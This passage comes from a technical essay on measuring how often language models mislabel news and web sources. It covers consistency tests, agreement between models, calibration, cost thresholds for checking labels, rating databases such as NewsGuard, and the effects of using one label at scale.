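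Naser then had another model search the web for a sample of the references. In that sample, 71 of the 75 references that scored between 65 and 79 were real, as were 8 of the 75 that scored lower. The 17% estimate is therefore much closer to the true rate than the estimate from the strict threshold, which was more than twice as high.

The same thing could easily happen with website owners. A model that names Newsquest's American parent company as the owner of the *Witney Gazette* hasn't invented anything. The tester should write down acceptable alternatives before the run, then recheck by hand random samples of the answers marked right and those marked wrong.

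### Repeating the question

Each site needs several answers, because a model may give a different one the next time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scored 92.4% on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which tests whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. A reasonable plan for sources is to word the question three ways and ask each version five times, at the randomness setting the agent normally uses. Yang and Menczer used one wording with randomness at its minimum, so their audit can't show how much the ratings vary.

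When a model gives different answers to the same question, that is a good sign it is guessing. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (2026) describes a model that gave three different wrong birthdays for the same person. In Naser's audit, references that a model gave in only one of three runs matched a real publication 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it gave at least twice. Part of that gap probably comes from the strict matching, since a slightly garbled title is less likely to recur and also less likely to match.

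Consistent answers are much weaker evidence of truth. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that three OpenAI models gave to difficult science and mathematics questions. Fifty-three people wrote their own prompts and collected 50 answers to each question. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model on the science questions. In about three-quarters of cases, at least 80% of its answers agreed, but the shared answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

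A model can repeat an error because it learned a false statement or because the same clue misleads it every time. For example, a model that associates the letters ALDF with an animal charity may well do so in all 15 answers.

Repeating a question works better when there are many possible wrong answers. Two guesses at a two-way label will often match by chance, but two guesses at a founding year seldom will. Ding's results fit this explanation. The rank correlation between consistency and correctness was between 0.20 and 0.38 for science questions with four options, and between 0.31 and 0.59 for mathematics questions with a thousand possible answers. The tester should therefore check whether the owner and founding year stay the same, and give less weight to a stable label.

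### What agreement between models is worth

Suppose that three models each give the right answer 80% of the time on a two-way label, such as "reliable" or "unreliable". If their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of sites (0.8³) and all three are wrong on 0.8% (0.2³). They agree on 52% of sites, and the share of those unanimous labels that is wrong is

0.008 / (0.512 + 0.008) ≈ 1.5%.

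If the models always make the same errors, they agree on every site and are wrong on 20% of them. Real models fall somewhere between this case and fully independent errors. We can model this simply by assuming that the three models always give the same answer on some share of sites and answer independently on the rest. That share equals the correlation between any two models' errors.

| Correlation between errors | Sites with a unanimous label | Unanimous labels that are wrong |
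|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 1.5% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 8.8% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 13.7% |
| 1 | 100% | 20% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between models' written answers, after the same correction for yes answers. Even a correlation of 0.25 makes a unanimous label almost six times as likely to be wrong.

The tester can work out the correlation from the results. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation ρ between their errors, the share of cases in which both are wrong is

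*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models each have an error rate of 20% and their errors have correlation ρ, the expected share of sites that both get wrong is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. If both are wrong on 36 of the 300 sites, or 12%, then ρ is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.5. The tester should calculate ρ separately for well-known, obscure and new sites, because the models' errors can appear correlated in the combined sample just because both make more errors on obscure sites.

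Using models from different companies does not solve the problem. When Gorbett and colleagues judged claims from the models' internal activity, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the rate at which both models accepted a false claim was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another way of reading the activity it was slightly higher. Each model's accuracy matters at least as much as which company made it.

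Research on other subjects gives mixed results for agreement between models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a panel of separately trained models can identify correct solutions to reasoning problems about as well as a model trained to do so. It attributes this to models agreeing on right answers but differing in their wrong ones.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so newer models won't necessarily make better panels.

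Source labels are probably more like the legal questions. There are few options, and a wrong one, such as a famous organisation with the same initials, often looks plausible. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) found a similar problem when three models labelled students' difficulties in mathematics tutoring. The models agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.76 to 0.78, but with human experts at only 0.52 to 0.60.

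Agreement between models on an open question, such as who owns the site, is better evidence. In Naser's audit, 16.5% of the references that only one model gave matched a real publication, compared with 87.4% of those that two models gave. Agreement still isn't proof, since five models named the same wrong owner for aldf.com. Disagreement is more useful in practice, because it shows which labels to look up first.

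### Hiding and swapping names

The steps so far test what the model states about a source. Swapping names, as in the AllSides experiment, tests whether the name affects what the agent does. The tester collects pairs of articles in which outlets A and B cover the same event, and has the agent choose one from each pair, once with the outlet names hidden, once with them shown and once with them swapped. The articles should be newer than the model's cut-off, because the model may remember where older ones appeared.

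Suppose the agent chooses A's article 54% of the time with the names hidden, 70% with the real names, and 38% when A's article carries B's name. The text then gives A an advantage of 4 percentage points over an even split, and the name moves the choice by 16 points in either direction. Real results won't be this symmetrical, but the calculation still shows whether the text or the name has more influence.

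Bylines, photo credits and phrases such as "told the *Guardian*" can identify an outlet even after the headline is deleted, so the tester should ask the model to name the publisher from the edited text. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* reports this check with Llama 3.3, which couldn't identify any of the 60 sites in the paper's test of new material.

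Another version of the test could put the name of an invented newspaper on some articles. If "Melvidra Herald" helps an article as much as a respected local paper's name does, the agent is responding to words such as "Herald" rather than to knowledge of the outlet.

### Reading the model's internal activity

With an open model, a developer can also examine the model's internal activity while it processes a claim. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 ways of judging claims without a search, using three models and nine datasets that included obscure facts and many languages. Methods based on internal activity often did better than those based on the probabilities of the model's words.

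Their own method, INTRA, takes a claim such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris". At each layer, it averages the activity over the chunks of text in the claim, giving more weight to the most informative ones. A simple classifier turns each average into a probability *p* that the claim is true. INTRA then combines the probabilities from roughly the middle third of the layers:

score = *b* + sum over layers of *β* × *q*(*p*).

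Here *q* puts the layers' probabilities on a common scale. The method learns *b* and a weight *β* for each layer from examples. A tester could give the method a claim such as "Newsquest owns witneygazette.co.uk" and get a score without asking the model to write anything.

The main difficulty is that such a classifier needs claims already known to be true or false, and it may do worse on a new subject. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims that two models both accept. It scored 0.82 (0.5 is chance) on the kind of material it was trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. A classifier trained on facts about cities may work poorly on newspapers, so the tester would have to check it against the same 300 sites.

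Internal activity can also reflect familiarity instead of truth. Naru News describes research by Anthropic in which a model had an "I don't know" response switched on by default, and a signal for familiar names turned it off. Sometimes the signal turned it off even though the model didn't know the answer. An invented address made of common newspaper words might also trigger the familiarity signal, which is another reason to include invented domains when testing these methods.

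### Which methods researchers have tried on sources

Much of this procedure borrows from tests of other kinds of knowledge.

| Method | Tried on news outlets or websites | Tried on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Letting the model decline | Yes, by Yang and Menczer | Yes |
| Sites or facts newer than the model | Yes, with 30 new sites | Yes, by Wu and colleagues |
| Invented names | Only to see which source a model follows, by Schuster and colleagues | Yes, by Jung and Gonen |
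| Confusable pairs | Only single cases, such as aldf.com | Yes, by Wu and colleagues |
| Checking the description | Yes, by hand for 200 sites, by Yang and Menczer | Yes, by Naser |
| Repeated questions | Only to measure how stable ratings are, by Neves and colleagues | Yes, by Ding and Naser |
| Comparing models | Yes, for ratings | Yes, by Gorbett and colleagues |
| Hidden or swapped names | Yes, by Khan and colleagues | Doesn't apply |
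| Internal activity | Only to trace the reputations of eight outlets, in *Brand-as-Memory* | Yes, by Vazhentsev and colleagues |

The two most important missing tests are asking models to describe invented websites and using the models' internal activity to detect false descriptions of real ones. Both methods have worked well enough on other subjects to be worth trying here, but their error rates there can't be applied to descriptions of sources.

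### Counting right, wrong and declined answers

Most tests of language models reward guessing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that four of the best-known benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer, so a model can only gain by guessing. A test of source labels should report how often the model was right, wrong or declined to answer for each group of sites.

Some newer benchmarks penalise guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests factual recall across many subjects, but not knowledge of sources. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower the score.

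One index still isn't enough, because a model that gets 50% right and declines the rest scores the same 50 as a model that gets 75% right and 25% wrong. The second model is far more dangerous for an agent that acts on every label it receives. For this reason, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes training a model to decline questions it can't answer, reports the rates of right, wrong and declined answers separately.

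The benchmark's hallucination rate has the opposite weakness. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, so a model can keep it low by declining almost everything. On Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the benchmark's results page, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest index, at 67, and gets 79% of the questions right. It therefore gets about 12% wrong out of the 21% it doesn't get right, a hallucination rate of more than 50%. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, but it is a very small model that probably declined most of the questions.

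The index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong. If a right label gains 1 point and a wrong one loses *k* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above *k* / (*k* + 1). With a penalty of 4 points, that threshold is 80%. A developer whose agent can look up a source may want a penalty like this, because the agent loses little by declining to answer from memory.

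### Checking the model's confidence

Calibration measures whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The tester asks the model for a confidence percentage with each label, groups the labels by confidence and counts how many in each group are right. This example uses 300 labels.

| Average stated confidence | Labels | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 170 | 85% | 10 points |
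| 75% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 5 points |
| 55% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 0 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap weighted by the number of labels in each row:

(200 × 10 + 60 × 5 + 40 × 0) / 300 ≈ 7.7 points.

The model is wrong about 15% of the labels it is most confident in, which matters more here than the average. If the agent keeps only those labels, its error rate falls from 22% to 15%, but it loses 64 correct labels. Yona and colleagues recommend plotting this trade-off at every confidence threshold instead of reporting a single number. A tester comparing two prompts or models can then see which keeps more correct labels at the same error rate.

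Agreement between a model's repeated answers may predict correctness better than its stated confidence. On 50 science questions, Ding found that agreement correlated with correctness at 0.31 and stated confidence at 0.21, though with so few questions the difference could be due to chance. The tester already has the repeated answers from step 5, so can calculate both.

### Weighting the results and allowing for luck

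The sample deliberately includes a larger share of obscure and new sites than an agent's real search results do, so its overall error rate isn't the one the agent's users would experience. To correct this, the tester multiplies each group's error rate by that group's share of the real search results, then adds the products. In this example, the model labels every site.

| Group | Share of real results | Wrong labels per 100 sites | Contribution to error rate |
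|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 70% | 2 | 1.4 points |
| Obscure | 25% | 20 | 5.0 points |
| New | 5% | 60 | 3.0 points |
| All | 100% | – | 9.4% |

The unweighted average would be about 27%, nearly three times the weighted 9.4%. With 100 sites in each group, the margin of error on the weighted figure is about ±3 percentage points. Invented domains get no weight because they don't appear in real results, and the pairs get none unless the agent encounters them. Their error rates belong on separate lines of the report.

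A model with a perfect score may still make errors. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 independent cases is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At an error rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%, so a tester who finds no errors in 300 cases can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%.

This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases. With no errors on 100 new sites, the true rate could still be about 3%, and with none on 30 French-language sites, it could be about 10%. Asking about each site 15 times doesn't lower the limit, because 4,500 answers about 300 sites cover only 300 sites. To show that the error rate is below 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 sites with no errors.

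## When the risk of a wrong label is acceptable

A developer who has measured how often a model mislabels sources still has to decide whether the error rate is low enough. The last premise of the argument for relying on memory is that the remaining errors cost less than checking would. A simple rule expresses this. The agent should accept a label from memory when

*p* × *E* < *C*,

where *p* is the probability that the label is wrong, *E* is the cost of a wrong label and *C* is the cost of a check.

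Suppose one wrong label is as bad as having to do 50 checks. Under the rule, a label can then go unchecked only if *p* is below 1/50, or 2%. At an error rate of 1%, 100 unchecked labels contain one error on average, which is as bad as 50 checks, so leaving them unchecked is better than doing 100 checks. At 5%, they contain five errors on average, which is as bad as 250 checks, so it is better to check all 100.

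*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes a version of this rule that Chow published in 1970 for programs that may decline to classify something. The paper points out that the program only has to determine which side of the threshold a probability falls on, not its exact value. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same threshold for models that can act on a decision or pass it to a person. The model should act if its chance of being right is at least 1 − *C*/*E*, which is 98% in this example.

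The probability has to be the chance that the particular label is wrong, not the model's average error rate. In the worked example at the end of the previous section, the model mislabelled 2% of well-known sites, 20% of obscure ones and 60% of new ones. With a threshold of 2%, accepting its labels for well-known sites would be no better than checking them, and the agent would have to check all the others.

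The cost of a check is usually easier to estimate than the cost of an error. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, calculates the cost of human review by multiplying reviewers' time by their hourly pay. Kerche and colleagues put the cost of classifying their 5,767 domains through Cloudflare at over US$5,000, or about 87 cents each. At that price, an error as costly as 50 checks would come to about $43. Looking up a .gov address in a saved copy of CISA's list costs almost nothing, so the agent should always do it, however good its memory is.

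### Can the model apply the rule itself?

A developer could leave the decision to the model, but models' default thresholds vary widely. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions about hotel bookings, loans, offensive comments and film recommendations. They told each model how accurate the available evidence was and recorded how often it passed the decision to a person. They used this to estimate the accuracy at which each model would act half the time.

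That accuracy was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same company. Two other models would have abstained from most decisions even with perfectly accurate evidence.

The models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the cases tested. With a threshold of 98%, a model that overestimates by five percentage points will accept labels that have only a 93% chance of being right, so the risk of a wrong label is 7% instead of the intended 2%.

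The models made better choices when the prompt said how bad an error was compared with passing the decision on, especially when they also reasoned before deciding. When an error was four times as bad, the share of correct choices rose from 62% to 79% for a small Qwen model and from 65% to 87% for GPT-5-mini. None of these decisions involved source labels, but the results suggest that a developer should measure the error rates and have an ordinary program apply the threshold.

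### When the check can be wrong too

The rule assumes that a check always gives the right answer. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out a more general version for a small model that can hand a task to a larger, fallible one. Applied to source labels, it accepts memory when

*p* < *C*/*E* + *e*,

where *e* is the error rate of the check. If an error costs 50 checks and the check is wrong 3% of the time, the threshold rises from 2% to 5%. If the check is wrong more often than the model's memory, it isn't worth making at any price.

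If a database covers only a share *v* of the sites the agent looks up, the first term becomes *C*/(*vE*), because some lookups return no answer. With 40% coverage, the threshold is 0.02/0.4 + 0.03, or 8%. This assumes the model is equally accurate on covered and uncovered sites. In practice, databases mostly cover well-known sites, where the model needs the least help.

Searching for information about a site is a fallible check of this kind. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a similar task, in which seven models described 500 entities taken from real chat logs. Searching every time raised the average score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, from 0.61 to 0.76. Search improved the factual accuracy of 44% of the model's poor or middling descriptions from memory, but made 32% of its good ones worse.

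Searching every time barely raised GPT-5.5's score, from 0.85 with memory alone to 0.86. Always choosing the better of its memory and search answers would have scored 0.94, so search helped in some cases, but it was difficult to know which ones.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

For many agents, trusting a bad source is worse than distrusting a good one, because another good source is often available. Each label therefore needs its own threshold. Suppose wrongly trusting a source is as bad as having to do 50 checks, and wrongly distrusting one is as bad as having to do 10. The agent should accept the label "reliable" without checking if there is less than a 2% chance that the source is bad, and "unreliable" if there is less than a 10% chance that it is good.

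The same model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. In the earlier example based on Loru and colleagues' findings, 10 of 100 search results come from unreliable sites. The model labels about 40 results unreliable, and more than three-quarters of those warnings are wrong. But it labels about 60 results reliable, and only one of those comes from an unreliable site, an error rate of 1.7%.

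The agent could therefore accept "reliable" labels and check every warning, which would save about 60 checks in 100. But if 30 of the 100 results came from unreliable sites, about 6% of the "reliable" labels would be wrong, and the agent would have to check all the results labeled "reliable" too. The models Loru and colleagues tested had also read each site's homepage, so the error rates from memory alone may be higher.

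### Four uses of the same label

How much harm a wrong label does depends mostly on what the agent does with it. The estimates of harm in this table are illustrations, and a developer would have to replace them with their own.

| Use | What a wrong label does | Cost of an error, in checks | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering results to read | Delays a good page | 2 | 50% |
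| Describing the sources in a dataset | Shifts a total | Depends on the study | Depends on the correction |
| Excluding sources | Removes a page without anyone noticing | 50 | 2% |
| Telling a user that an outlet is unreliable | Misleads the user and harms the outlet | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Ordering results is the safest use, because the agent can still open a page it ranked too low. Even a label only somewhat better than chance will save the agent some reading. But if the agent always stops after three pages, ranking a good source tenth is the same as excluding it.

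Excluding a source is riskier than ranking it lower, because nobody sees the missing page and so nobody complains. The damage is worst when there is no substitute, as when only a small-town paper covered a council meeting. Models also have the least information about small and new outlets. Unless a rating supports exclusion, the agent should move a doubtful source down the list and leave it available.

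An agent that tells a user "this newspaper is unreliable" is making a factual claim about a named organisation. The user may repeat the claim, and the newspaper may dispute it. To justify making such claims from the model's memory, developers would need to test it on about 3,000 sites, which few will ever do. The agent can instead report a rating, with the rater's name and the date. "NewsGuard scored this site 45 out of 100 in March" is easier to verify, and it stays true even if someone disagrees with the score.

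### Correcting a total when individual labels are wrong

A researcher describing a large dataset doesn't need every label to be right. To estimate what share of a chatbot's citations go to government sites, they can correct the total for the labeling model's known error rates. Rogan and Gladen published the correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to labels from language models.

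It uses two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real government sites that the model labels as government. Specificity is the share of other sites that it correctly labels as something else. As *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains, the observed share combines correct labels with false ones:

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true).

Solving for the true share gives

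true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, an observed share of 30% gives a corrected share of 0.25/0.85, or about 29%. An observed share of 8% gives 0.03/0.85, or about 3.5%. The correction hardly changes the first figure but reduces the second by more than half.

For example, if 35 of 1,000 sites belong to governments, the model finds about 32 of them. It also mislabels 5% of the other 965, or about 48 sites, so it counts about 80 government sites in total. For rare categories, most of the bias comes from false positives, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out in a study of social media posts.

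In this example, the formula gives a negative number if the observed share is below 5%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to compare reviews of scientific papers, sets such results to zero. A result of zero then means that the model's errors alone could account for every positive label, though a few real cases may still exist.

The correction is accurate only if the two error rates are estimated accurately. If the researcher estimates specificity from 100 sites and the model labels 95 correctly, the true specificity could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. The observed 30% would then correct to between about 24% and 32%, and the observed 8% to between zero and nearly 7%. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the corrected difference between two test conditions could have been anything from −15 to +20 percentage points, too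 wide a range to support any conclusion.

The test sites must also resemble the sites in the dataset. A model may correctly label 98% of frequently cited sites and 80% of rarely cited ones, so error rates that count each site once don't apply to a total that counts each citation. A researcher comparing two chatbots should measure the model's error rates separately on each chatbot's citations, because one chatbot may cite more obscure sites than the other.

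Labels that are useless for warnings can still produce a good estimate of how many sites are unreliable, though not of which ones. The model that flagged about 40 of 100 results had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 65%. Correcting the flagged share for these error rates gives (0.405 + 0.65 − 1)/0.55, or 10%, which is the true share. But if the true specificity were 60%, the same flagged share would give only 1%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, as it is for any weak classifier.

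### What each kind of check costs and misses

| Check | Cost | Coverage | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix rule or registry | Almost nothing | Public bodies with reserved suffixes | Misses official sites on ordinary addresses and gives no reliability rating |
| Rating database | A licence, then very little per lookup | Mostly popular news sites | Missing, outdated or disputed ratings |
| Search on demand | A fee and some time for each site | Sites that others have written about | May repeat the site's own claims or overturn a correct label |
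| Reading the page | Processing the full text | Any page that the agent can open | The publisher controls the text |

Rating databases are the most direct replacement for a model's memory of an outlet's reputation. NewsGuard (2026) announced in May that its browser extension now shows scores next to the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. When ChatGPT cited TASS, the Russian state news agency, in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings, the extension displayed a score of 15 out of 100. The extension covers more than 13,000 sites and costs $4.95 a month.

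The extension helps the reader, but it shows the score only after the chatbot has chosen its sources. To influence that choice, a developer needs to give the agent access to the ratings. NewsGuard sells companies a larger set of ratings, covering more than 35,000 sources that it says account for at least 95% of online engagement.

A model can judge a site that no database covers by reading the page. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's scores for web pages with those of two graduate students, using eight measures of quality, each scored from 1 to 5. Across 45 pages, the average difference was 0.37 points for factual accuracy, 0.41 for the site's authority and 0.91 for how up to date the page was. These differences are fairly small, but the researchers also used the 45 pages to choose examples for the model's instructions, so the model might do worse on new pages.

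The model's scores were noticeably worse when it read summaries or excerpts instead of full pages, so this check takes a lot of computation for long documents. A page seldom includes an outside opinion of its publisher, so the authority score probably depends partly on what the model already knew about the publisher.

An agent can become less accurate as it reads more. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) checked whether cited pages supported the facts in agents' reports. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The experiment didn't involve checks on publishers, but its results are a good reason to run such checks in a separate program and give the main agent only the resulting label.

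### Objections to rating databases

The most obvious objection to source ratings is that they have gaps. Yang's study of AI search systems found 83,533 cited domains. Even if these included all 35,000 of NewsGuard's sources, more than half would have no NewsGuard rating. Many of those sites aren't news outlets and may not need one, but the agent still has to decide how to treat a company blog or a campaign group's site. Ratings that cover a high share of online engagement can also cover a small country or a specialist subject poorly.

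The cost of licensing ratings is a problem mainly for small developers and academic researchers. The consumer price of NewsGuard's browser extension is a poor guide to what a company would pay to use the ratings in its own product. Licences can also restrict publication, which is why Lin and colleagues could print only five of NewsGuard's scores.

The most serious objection is political bias. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, soon to become chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, wrote to Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft and accused NewsGuard of being part of a "censorship cartel". The company has also faced criticism from elsewhere on the political spectrum. Consortium News, a site critical of American foreign policy, sued NewsGuard in 2023 over the rating it received, and a federal court dismissed the case in 2025.

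NewsGuard replies that trained journalists apply the same apolitical criteria to every site, and that some conservative outlets score higher than liberal competitors. This answers the charge that it simply marks down one side, but the journalists could still apply the criteria with a smaller bias. Counting high-scoring outlets on each side can't show whether they do, because the outlets may differ in quality.

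A different complaint about MBFC is that its method leaves too much to its reviewers' judgement. MBFC publishes the method and its reasons for each rating, so readers can at least examine them. Wikipedia's editors still list it as generally unreliable because it publishes its own work without outside review.

Relying on a model's memory instead doesn't avoid these problems. The model may have learned MBFC's ratings from the web, and the models tested so far seem to add their own political lean. An outlet can appeal against a published rating, but it can't easily find out what a model has learned about it. A developer worried about bias would do better to use two raters and treat their disagreements as unsettled. They could also use the raters' individual criteria, since whether an outlet discloses its owners is easier to check than a score of 57.

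### Combining rules, lookups, memory and search

These methods fail on different sites, so an agent can try them in turn, starting with the easiest, and stop at the first good answer. Kerche and colleagues did something similar to find each site's country. When the domain suffix didn't identify the country, they used the registration record, and then the country that supplied most of the site's traffic. Finally, they classified the most cited news sites by hand. Only a tiny fraction of the results were left without a country.

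For source labels, a reasonable order is:

1. A program extracts the registered domain and compares it with official registries and suffix rules.
2. If they don't settle the label, the program looks the domain up in a database of types or ratings.
3. If the database has no entry, the model states whether it recognises the site and who owns it. The agent accepts a label only if the model recognises the site and has a low enough measured error rate for that kind of label and site.
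4. If the site is still unlabelled and matters to the answer, the agent searches for independent descriptions of it or reads several of its articles.
5. If that fails, the label is "unknown".

Memory comes third because a model shouldn't overrule an official registry, and because a database lookup costs little once the developer has paid for the licence. The last step matters too, because an agent that treats "unknown" as "unreliable" will exclude every new outlet.

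Developers may be able to improve the third step by reading the model's internal activity instead of asking what it knows. Wu, Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from this activity whether a model needed a tool. Its predictions were generally more accurate than the model's own answers. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a similar method reduced tool use by 38% with a 1.7% loss of accuracy. No one has yet tested either method on source labels, and both require access to the model's internals.

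Letting the model decide when to search is also risky. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave five commercial models questions about widely known facts and about news from after their training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast chose very well, searching for over 90% of the recent questions and only 1% of the familiar ones. Mistral Small searched for just 20% of the recent questions and often declined to answer the rest.

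Even the better models may miss that a source has changed owners. A question about recent news often contains a clue that it is recent, but the address dailytidings.com is the same as when a newspaper owned it. A program should therefore trigger the search whenever the registration date or another record conflicts with the remembered label.

The agent should store each label with its origin and date, as in this illustration.

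| Site | Label | Origin | Date that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| irs.gov | US federal agency | CISA's list | Date of the saved copy |
| A national newspaper | 85 out of 100 | Rating database | Date of the assessment |
| oxfordmail.co.uk | Local newspaper | Model's memory | Model's knowledge cut-off |
| dailytidings.com | Former newspaper, new owner | Search | Date of the search |
| A two-month-old site | Unknown | No source found | Date of the last attempt |

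Recording where each label came from keeps a model's guess from looking like a verified fact months later. It also lets a developer who changes models recheck the labels that came from the old model's memory and keep those from registries.

### What AI companies publish about judging sources

Kerche and colleagues note that AI companies disclose little about which sources their systems retrieve or how they select them. The most useful public evidence is in system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its model. In April 2026, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI company to publish them for its chat products, although xAI had also released some of Grok's in 2025.

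Anthropic also published example prompts from its research system. One lists warning signs for search agents to watch for, such as news aggregators in place of original reports, unnamed sources, marketing language and speculation presented as fact. Most of these signs are in the page's text, so an agent can look for them without knowing the publisher's reputation. When the company tested the system, a model also graded whether the agents had chosen primary sources over weaker secondary ones.

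These instructions are sensible, but they leave most of the decision to the model, and an outsider can't learn from them what error rate Anthropic accepts. On its help page, Anthropic advises users to review the sources that Claude cites, saying that the quality of its answers depends on them. That is fair advice, but it leaves the checking to users, who can't see the sources that Claude rejected.

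xAI has given its model a much broader instruction. In July 2025 it told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", as Fortune (2025) reported. This applies one label to thousands of outlets, whatever their individual records. Later that week, new instructions told Grok not to trust mainstream media blindly. According to The Decoder, Grok's answers to a question about gender changed within three days, and xAI restored an earlier prompt on 15 July. The company changed several instructions at once, so the shift can't be attributed to the one about the media.

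### One label used by millions of people

The rule compares the harm from one wrong label with the effort of one check. A fair objection is that a wrong label may do little harm in one answer but a lot when the same model applies it for millions of users.

People's mistakes partly cancel out. If 1,000 readers each wrongly distrust a random 5% of good newspapers, each of those newspapers loses about 50 readers. If all 1,000 rely on a model that wrongly distrusts 5% of good newspapers, those newspapers lose all 1,000 readers and the rest lose none. The average error rate is the same, but all the harm falls on a few newspapers. Readers who switch to another company's model may still distrust the same newspapers, because models tend to make similar judgements.

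The rule can take this into account. If a stored label affects *N* answers, the developer should accept it from memory only when

*p* × *N* × *E* < *C*.

Suppose a label affects a million answers, and a wrong label does harm equivalent to only a hundredth of a check in each. The total harm is equivalent to 10,000 checks, so the acceptable error rate is 0.01%. No test of a few hundred sites could show that a model meets that standard, so the last premise fails for any source that a popular agent uses often.

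However, the developer has to pay for each check only once. In Kerche and colleagues' data, 500 domains made up 84.3% of the news sources. Even at $100 each, careful checks of all 500 would cost $50,000, which is very little for a product with millions of users. Repeating the checks every year would also catch many changes of ownership. At that scale, checking common sources costs much less per answer, so relying on memory for them is harder to justify.

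The remaining sources are rare ones, for which *N* is small and a check takes more effort per use. An outlet may be rare because it is new, local or published in a less common language. It may also be rare because agents keep passing over it, so a low *N* shouldn't be a reason to exclude it from memory.

An agent can concentrate attention on a few outlets even if all its labels are correct, so checking labels doesn't solve every problem of scale. Kerche and colleagues measured this concentration by picking one outlet at random from each of two answers and calculating the chance that they match. If the chance is 1 in 100, the system behaves as if it drew evenly on 100 outlets. For English questions about events in a single Latin American country, all four chatbots drew on fewer outlets by this measure than the search engines did, but the results for questions in local languages were mixed.

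People searching in their own country and language also saw less domestic news from chatbots than from search engines. Domestic outlets made up 41.3% of the search engines' news sources, and the chatbots' shares were 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. The study doesn't show whether the models' memory of outlets' reputations caused this difference, because the chatbots' search tools could also have caused it. A developer can reduce the difference by setting a minimum share of domestic sources for questions about local events.

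Outsiders may soon be able to examine these choices. In August 2026 the European Union designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under its Digital Services Act. According to Kerche and colleagues, OpenAI must now assess the risks from how ChatGPT retrieves and selects sources, and approved researchers can request data about them. If the data include sources that ChatGPT found but didn't use, researchers could see which outlets it regularly leaves out.
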